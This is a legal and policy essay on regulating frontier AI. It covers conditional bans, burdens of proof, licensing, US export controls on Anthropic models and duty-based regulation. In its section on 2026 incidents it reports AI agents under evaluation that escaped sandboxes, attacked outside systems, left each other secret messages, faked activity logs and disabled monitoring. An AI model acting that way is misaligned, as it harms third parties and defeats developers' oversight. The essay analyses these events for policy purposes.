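The main argument for a conditional ban is that a duty to test a model, by itself, still allows the developer to release it after an alarming result. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. A statutory ban would make that promise enforceable and bind competitors that never made it. A broad condition, such as "unreasonable risk", also covers dangers that the drafters did not foresee. American statutes on consumer products and toxic chemicals already use that phrase.

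Opponents reply that nobody can measure the risk well enough to apply the condition. A common test of reasonableness, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a safeguard costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L from p₁ to p₂, leaving it out is unreasonable when

C < (p₁ − p₂) × L.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would cut the chance of an attack causing $10 billion in damage by 80%. If the chance without it is 1 in 200, the safeguard prevents $40 million in expected losses, and a release without it is unreasonable. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents only $8 million, and the release is reasonable. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities for an attack that has never happened.

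It is also unclear what a model's danger should be compared with. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find in public sources, but left open how to treat a model that was no more dangerous than a competitor's existing product. A release ban may also discourage testing, because a bad result would be the best evidence against the company. That is a strong reason to combine the ban with a duty to test and keep records, as both bills did.

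These objections are convincing for borderline models but much less so for flagrant cases. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could guide novices through making a weapon, and the developer released it without safeguards, a court would not need a precise probability to call the risk unreasonable. The disclosure duties that replaced the ban would require the developer to publish a summary of its assessment, but would not by themselves forbid the release. A narrower ban on releases that a developer's own evidence showed to be dangerous would have closed this gap.

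### Who has to prove the condition

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Let q be the probability, on the available evidence, that a model is too dangerous to release, and let s be how sure a decision-maker must be before ruling for the side that carries the burden. If the state must prove danger, it can stop the release only when

q > s.

If the developer must prove safety, it can release the model only when

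q < 1 − s.

When s is 0.9, the two rules give opposite results for every model with q between 0.1 and 0.9. Most disputed frontier models would probably fall in that range. In ordinary civil cases s is about 0.5, so the rules differ only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden still matters at that standard, because the side that carries it has to gather the evidence and loses if there is none.

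Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The prosecution must prove that a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that purpose. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent.

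The EU regulation does not expressly assign the burden of proof, but an authority must ordinarily prove the breach, including the lack of adequate safeguards, before it can fine a company. In Britain, if the evidence left a 60% chance that a company had skipped a reasonable precaution, prosecutors who had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt would lose. But section 99 requires the company to show that it more likely than not took every reasonable step, so it would be convicted if the prosecution had proved the rest of its case. To protect the presumption of innocence, English courts have sometimes interpreted such clauses as requiring defendants only to raise the issue. But the same Act expressly provides for that lighter burden for a different offence, which makes it harder to read into section 99.

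A British company therefore has a strong reason to test its safeguards and keep the results, even though section 99 does not mention testing. A European company has less reason, although the preamble's requirement that safeguards work "demonstrably" also encourages testing and record-keeping.

| Type of rule | Position before anyone has proved anything | Who must produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
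| Release ban in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | The company may release | The state must show an unreasonable risk |
| EU ban, applied to a general image model | The company may sell | The authority must ordinarily show inadequate safeguards |
| UK offence of supplying an image generator | The company may sell, but risks prosecution | The prosecution must show what the tool was for, and the accused must show all reasonable steps |
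| Licence | The company must wait | The applicant must satisfy the agency |
| Licence with automatic approval after a deadline | The company must wait until the deadline | The applicant goes first, then the agency must find a reason to refuse in time |

### Licensing as a ban with a way out

A licensing law forbids an activity but lets an agency permit it for applicants who meet certain conditions. Under such a law, a company that wants to release a model has to test it, document the results and convince the agency that the conditions are met. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a licensing system for models that its outright ban does not cover.

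The main argument for licensing is that the developer is best placed to supply the evidence. It has the model, the test results and the engineers, and it earns money from the release. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to get that evidence from the company, possibly after the model was already on the market. If the developer had published the weights, the attorney general could not have recalled every copy, even after winning in court.

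Licensing also puts the burden of delay on the applicant. A possibly harmless model stays off the market while officials read the application, whereas under a release ban a possibly dangerous one can stay on sale while the government builds its case. Small companies would find the wait harder than large ones would. Automatic approval after a deadline would help them, but an understaffed agency might then approve models it had not properly examined.

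A licence cannot sensibly require proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a failed attempt to elicit the ability is only weak evidence that it is absent. The agency would have to accept more limited evidence, such as the results of specified tests run by skilled evaluators with a fixed amount of time and computing power. The licence, like a duty to evaluate, would then depend on the quality of the tests, but under a licence a company whose model failed them could not release it.

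Licensing in the United States would also raise constitutional questions. If a court treated a model or its output as speech, a licensing requirement could count as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and go promptly to court. Applied to AI, that ruling would remove much of the advantage that licensing gives the regulator, though the government could still delay a release briefly while it made its case.

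### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026, the US government rejected licensing in an executive order, and ten days later it imposed a licence requirement on one company. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would share frontier models with the government for review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but argues that the order laid the foundation for a mandatory system by planning a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous. The legal forum Just Security observed that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

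On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which quotes the letter, explains that it imposed a licence requirement. Anthropic needed the department's permission to send the models abroad or release them to a foreign national anywhere. Anthropic described the letter as an order to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, including its own employees, as quoted by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Several early analyses relied on that description because the government had not published the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June.

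The letter was therefore a conditional ban that did not apply to Americans. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice. A ban that depends on who the user is can become a total ban if the company cannot tell its users apart.

According to Mayer Brown, the government acted after an American company reported that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. Such a bypass could expose abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The Commerce Department did not have to settle this disagreement before its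 letter took effect. Under SB 1047's release ban, by contrast, the state would have had to persuade a court that the bypass made the risk unreasonable.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that officials have regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale. The letter covered foreign nationals of every country, although the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia.

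It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and to a bill in Congress that would extend the controls to remote access. The best counterargument is that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard article disputes this argument. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner ordinary compiled software as a release of technology, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

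On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Three days later, the department exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the requirement for both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

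The government attached conditions when it lifted the ban. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks and address them, among other commitments. In effect, the company accepted new duties in return for permission to sell its models. No legislature had debated those duties, and other developers could not tell whether the same terms would apply to them.

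Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that acted only after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. This criticism of the process is fair, but the government may still have been right about the danger. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of the legal reasoning, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. A conditional ban can also take effect much faster than a lawsuit. In this case, Anthropic disabled the models on the day the letter arrived. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish the technical characteristics that trigger a control. Every developer would then know the condition in advance, and a court could check whether a model met it.

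The controls also made cooperation with the government less voluntary for other developers. On 26 June, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models only to a small group of trusted partners at first. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and reports that the administration completed it in early August without publishing it. A company that refuses to take part breaks no published rule, but it now knows that officials can restrict its product by letter.

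### When a ban prevents testing

The UK's ban on child abuse images shows how a ban can obstruct the testing needed to enforce it. Making such an image is a serious crime, even with AI, so a developer could not safely test whether its model would produce one. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, supporters of changing the law argued that testers could face prosecution for images they created during testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Without such tests, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model refuses related requests or whether its training data contained abuse images.

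The government proposed an exemption that month. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that "authorised testers" would be able to examine models before release. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, these testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online.

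The proposal became section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The section has been in force since 29 June and allows a minister to make regulations that create defences for people the minister has authorised. Until a minister makes those regulations and authorises a particular tester, that tester runs the same legal risk as before. The regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorisation and make it a crime to break the conditions.

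The exemption is a form of licensing. It keeps the general ban, which is sensible because an open exception for "testing" would give offenders an easy excuse. But under it, a developer cannot decide on its own to run a test, however urgent, and a small charity may struggle to meet the conditions or pay the fee.

The Act will also make it a crime to possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, but this offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the new power could let approved organisations hold such tools to study them. It adds that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers in general.

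The EU partly addressed the problem in the ban itself. The AI Act does not cover most testing before a product reaches the market, and the new ban on child abuse material allows for defences in national law. The preamble gives evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as examples of legitimate use. However, the criminal law on such material still varies between member states, so an evaluator could comply with the AI Act and still commit a crime under national law. Tests for intimate images of adults are easier to arrange, because an evaluator can use photographs of people who have agreed to take part.

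## How both kinds of rule applied to the 2026 AI agent incidents

British law on child abuse images can stop a developer from testing its model. In the summer of 2026, regulators faced the opposite problem when tests caused damage. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction, broke into outside organisations' systems while their developers were measuring the agents' ability to hack. No law in force had a rule written for that situation, so the incidents are a good way to see how far the existing duties and bans extend.

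### The attacks and how they became known

In July, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. To measure that ability accurately, the company had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said they had accessed five customer datasets.

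Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. In its account, published on 21 July, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But there had been earlier signs. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

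OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six problem runs in three incidents, the earliest from April. That is about one run in 23,500, but a developer that runs tests on this scale can expect rare failures. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

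Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four non-profits, lists later cases, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The public learned of the incidents from a victim, journalists and the developers' own announcements. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

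### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways. The quoted words come from AGORA's text.

| Type of incident | Key words | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
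| The developer loses control of the model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Control lost, but no reported injury |
| The model deceives its developer | "deceptive techniques" to subvert controls or monitoring, with an exclusion for some evaluations | Open to dispute |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

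Snow was clearly right about the first three categories. The California Legislature deliberately required actual injury. According to one of its analyses, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Without that limit in the loss-of-control category, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

The fourth category is harder to dismiss, because agents that fake their own activity logs appear to be using deception against the developer's monitoring. The statute's exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads it as covering OpenAI's test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. The exclusion better fits an experiment that Anthropic ran in April, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated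 system.

Even on this reading, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute gives no method for measuring an increase. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test pose no such risk, while the state could answer that 700 agents evading supervision plainly do. Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, so his testimony should not count as a ruling on them.

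OpenAI's later disclosures raise the same question outside a test. In October, the company reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

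### The AI Act's research exemption

The European Commission lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that its rules for advanced models cover. The incidents therefore involve risks that the AI Act addresses. The dispute is over whether the Act applies while a developer is still testing.

Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

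Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. On a plain reading, that includes an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The exemption also has a sensible purpose, because a company might run fewer experiments if it had to satisfy a regulator before each one.

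The Commission has several possible answers. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if nothing that happened before release counted. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real servers at Hugging Face. However, the Act defines that phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside one. It would be odd for a company to lose the exemption because its experiment went wrong, but perhaps at least as odd for it to keep the exemption while its agents were attacking someone else.

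A better argument for the Commission may depend on which models took part. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, testing it was not pre-release testing, and OpenAI's continuing duties for that model would apply. The same question arises for each of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents. This approach could awkwardly allow the AI Office to investigate the weaker model's role but not the stronger model's.

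If the Act applies, it fits these events better than SB 53 does, because the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach does not depend on anyone being hurt. But the attack came before the AI Office could enforce the duties, so OpenAI could also contest a fine for conduct in July.

Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, notes that the Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers to its requests for information or for blocking an evaluation, whether or not the company has broken any other rule. A developer that believed its tests were exempt could argue that the Commission had no right to ask about them, but it would run a considerable risk if it answered falsely.

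### California's suit under two general bans

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that were not written with AI in mind: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

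The caption and the introduction do not mention SB 53. The statute could still matter to the case, because California courts treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies are part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, or if the statements concerned catastrophic risk, the alleged conduct might also breach SB 53.

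*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta summing up the law at a press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is a conditional ban that includes a duty of care. It is also extremely open-ended, because no statute lists the proper safeguards for testing an AI agent. A court will have to decide afterward what they were, based on evidence about what OpenAI knew.

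Some of that evidence looks strong. OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. To show that the company misled people, he only has to compare what it promised with what it did, so the claim does not depend on anyone's definition of a safe sandbox.

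The nuisance claim is less certain. The known damage in July fell mainly on one company and some of its customers, so OpenAI can argue that the injury was private. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet could be the next target, including those that run hospitals and power grids. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017, an appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, but that hazard was already in a great many houses.

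Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, to return money it obtained improperly, and to give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for OpenAI. The figure could be vastly higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing communications about surgical mesh.

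The court's orders may matter more than the money. To stop a nuisance of this kind, a judge might require OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor its agents continuously and report escapes. A general ban would then have led to specific duties, though they would bind only one developer and might take years to impose.

OpenAI first replied in a press statement. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The fact that other developers have the same problem would not excuse a misleading statement, but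 it could help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its competitors'.

The non-profits had sued four days earlier under the same Unfair Competition Law, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). One plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had asked for something more measured than the Sanders-Casar bill. If the non-profits won, they would get a development ban that no legislature had passed. Unlike Bonta, they are private plaintiffs, so the law requires them to show that they themselves lost money or property. A judge may also be reluctant to use a law about business practices to decide whether an entire industry should stop development.

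### Would a duty to report near misses have helped?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A duty to report near misses would have removed the condition that kept the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53. It would have done little to reveal that attack, which became public within days, but it would have helped with an earlier incident. Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed. If OpenAI had reported the hijacking promptly, officials could have questioned its safeguards before July, and Anthropic might have reviewed its own test runs sooner.

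A duty to report near misses depends on the developer noticing them, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. OpenAI did not connect the July attack to its own tests until Hugging Face contacted it. A reporting deadline that started at discovery would therefore have begun after the damage was done.

OpenAI has asked for something close to this combination. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August the company called on California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. It had once opposed SB 53, and was the first major developer to request changes.

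Its proposed wording is narrow, covering only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" brings in near misses, and the Hugging Face attack would clearly count. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not, since it exposed no confidential information. An escape that stayed within OpenAI's own network probably would not count either, even though agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems there, according to Bonta. Such an escape is arguably the most useful warning, because it comes before any outsider is hurt.

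A wider reporting trigger would produce many more reports. The non-profits describe companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of loss-of-control events. The Office of Emergency Services could not examine thousands of reports closely. Legislators could require immediate reports when an agent reaches an outside system or disables monitoring, and periodic totals for less serious escapes.

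### Containment duties and a ban on internet access

Reporting rules work after something has gone wrong, whereas a containment duty would require a developer to keep a dangerous model isolated while testing it. The result of the July case would depend on how strictly the legislature worded the duty. OpenAI did use a sandbox, and its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Under a duty to take reasonable precautions, the state would have to show that a careful developer would have built a better sandbox or acted on the warning signs, which is much the same argument Bonta must now make. A strict duty to prevent escape would be far easier to enforce, because the escape itself would be the breach, but it would also penalise a company that had done everything experts recommended.

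A ban on testing such models with internet access looks simpler than either version, but what it covered would depend on its wording. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, and the agents got out through an internal service that fetched software from public sources. A ban on "internet access" might not have covered this arrangement, while a ban on any direct or indirect connection would have. Anthropic's tests would have breached both wordings, but only by mistake, because the company believed the models were in a simulation. A ban cannot stop a company from breaching it unknowingly, but it can give the company a strong reason to check its settings before each test, especially if ignorance is no defence.

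If evaluators could never test agents on the open internet, where customers use them, they might miss how the agents behave there. Anthropic seems to have accepted that drawback for now. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A legislature could limit a permanent ban on such access to tests of hacking ability with the safety filters off. It could not sensibly ban switching the filters off, because tests with the filters on can understate a model's abilities. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities therefore creates some of the danger, and it needs an accompanying containment rule.

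### Scott Wiener's case for SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it had several triggers. In July, he had told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. The governor's office responded to criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which it said legislators had designed to be updated as threats evolve.

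The text of SB 1047 gives Wiener's view considerable support. Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured, and the definition included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The incident did have to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised the same objection it could raise against SB 53's fourth category. But the deadline would also have run from when the company had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the irregular activity in May might have triggered it.

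The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. That is possible, although an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its written procedures might have missed a flaw that its own engineers had not found. All of these provisions are duties. SB 1047 would also have banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it exempted reasonable evaluation, so to invoke the ban the state would first have had to prove that OpenAI's test was unreasonable.

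## What duty-based regulation achieved in other fields

Supporters of SB 1047 believe that yearly audits and prompt reports would have made OpenAI more careful. The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether such duties work, but similar duties have existed for decades in pollution control, workplace safety and employment. Researchers have studied some of these duties with comparison groups, and one team ran a randomised experiment. Companies often changed their behaviour, though sometimes only for a few years, and sometimes in ways that legislators probably did not want.

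### Planning duties and toxic chemicals

To reduce a factory's pollution, a regulator can require a particular filter or limit emissions. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another approach, in which the factory must study its own hazards and write a plan to reduce them. This approach is called management-based because it targets how a company plans rather than its equipment or its results. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) placed nearly all Western AI regulation until then in this category. SB 53's safety framework also belongs in it.

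American food law, for example, requires a meat plant to map its production process, identify the points where it can control contamination, and set a limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The plant must then check that it meets those limits, correct any failure and keep records. It chooses the limits and needs no approval in advance, but inspectors can read its records and reject an inadequate plan.

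Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one technical rule and the government cannot easily measure the harm. The second condition clearly holds for frontier AI, since nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. The first is less obvious, because only a handful of companies build these models and their methods are broadly similar. But Coglianese and Lazer also count rapid change as a kind of variety, and a technical rule for AI could be obsolete within a year.

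In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for duty-based regulation of AI. They point out that a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from learning to discriminate through postcodes, whereas a company with a duty to look for discrimination might find the problem. They would still accept fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm.

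The usual objection to requiring plans is that a company can write one without intending to follow it. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) lists this as the method's main drawback, since regulators struggle to tell whether a firm is planning responsibly. Some laws on toxic chemicals are a good test of this objection because they required a plan and almost nothing else.

In the 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Campaigners seemed likely to win a law that banned or phased out many chemicals. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), industry negotiated a planning duty to avoid those bans, and the legislature passed it unanimously in 1989. Factories that used large quantities of toxic chemicals had to analyse how they used them, write a plan to use less,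 and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they did not have to carry it out.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states that adopted laws imposing a planning duty on factories in the 1990s. The study compared changes at just over 31,000 factories in states with and without the duty. Factories under the duty cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes so that they produced less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that these factories cut toxic releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories did.

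The effect seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. One plausible reason is that the first plans included most of the cheap improvements, which left few for later plans.

The study used releases that factories themselves reported to a federal inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that reported releases can rise or fall depending on whether regulators can verify them, so some of the improvement may not have been real. States that chose to pass these laws may also have put pressure on polluters in other ways. But other research also found reductions. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which followed nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years, estimated that a broader group of state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11% to 15%. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) found that a typical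 project to reduce waste at its source cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. These results make it plausible that a duty to look for such projects would lower pollution.

A factory that plans how to waste less solvent may find savings it had overlooked, because it will need to buy less. An AI developer has less to gain from its own plan. Some AI safeguards also help the business, such as better protection against model theft, but many cost money or delay a release.

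SB 53 discourages developers from making ambitious promises, because it requires them to follow their own frameworks. Massachusetts factories, by contrast, could list ambitious options in their plans without legal risk, which may have made the plans more honest and more useful to the engineers who read them.

### Who pays the auditor

An audit could show whether a company's plan is real, but only if the auditor reports the truth. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when factories neither choose nor pay their auditors.

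The law already had safeguards against dishonest audits. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But a factory typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

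The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system that lasted two years, while the rest continued as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
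- In the second year, the fund paid more to auditors whose readings had been closer to the repeat readings.

To set the accuracy payments, the researchers divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant by the normal spread of readings for that pollutant, then averaged the results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

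Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The reform made such false readings about 80% less likely, which would bring the rate down to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

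The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the normal variation between factories, and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. It reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and truthful audits made those penalties more likely.

Because the researchers introduced the reform as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. With higher pay alone, auditors might have kept the extra money without improving their audits, and repeat measurements would have had less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

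This study is probably the most useful one for anyone designing AI audits, because they involve the same conflict of interest. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a developer that can choose its auditor can avoid one known to be difficult. A state could instead collect a levy from developers and assign auditors from an approved pool. Assigned auditors would also not have to negotiate the scope of their work, which METR and Redwood had to do at OpenAI.

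Repeat testing would be harder to copy for AI. Competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but competent teams who try to elicit a dangerous ability from a model may get very different results, and the gap could mean that one team lied or just that the other was more skilful. Paying evaluators to agree might also encourage them to run the same easy tests. A state could more safely repeat the parts of an audit that have a definite answer, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described and whether its monitoring covered all its agents. There may also be too few qualified evaluators for a lottery to work well.

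### Britain's general duty of workplace safety

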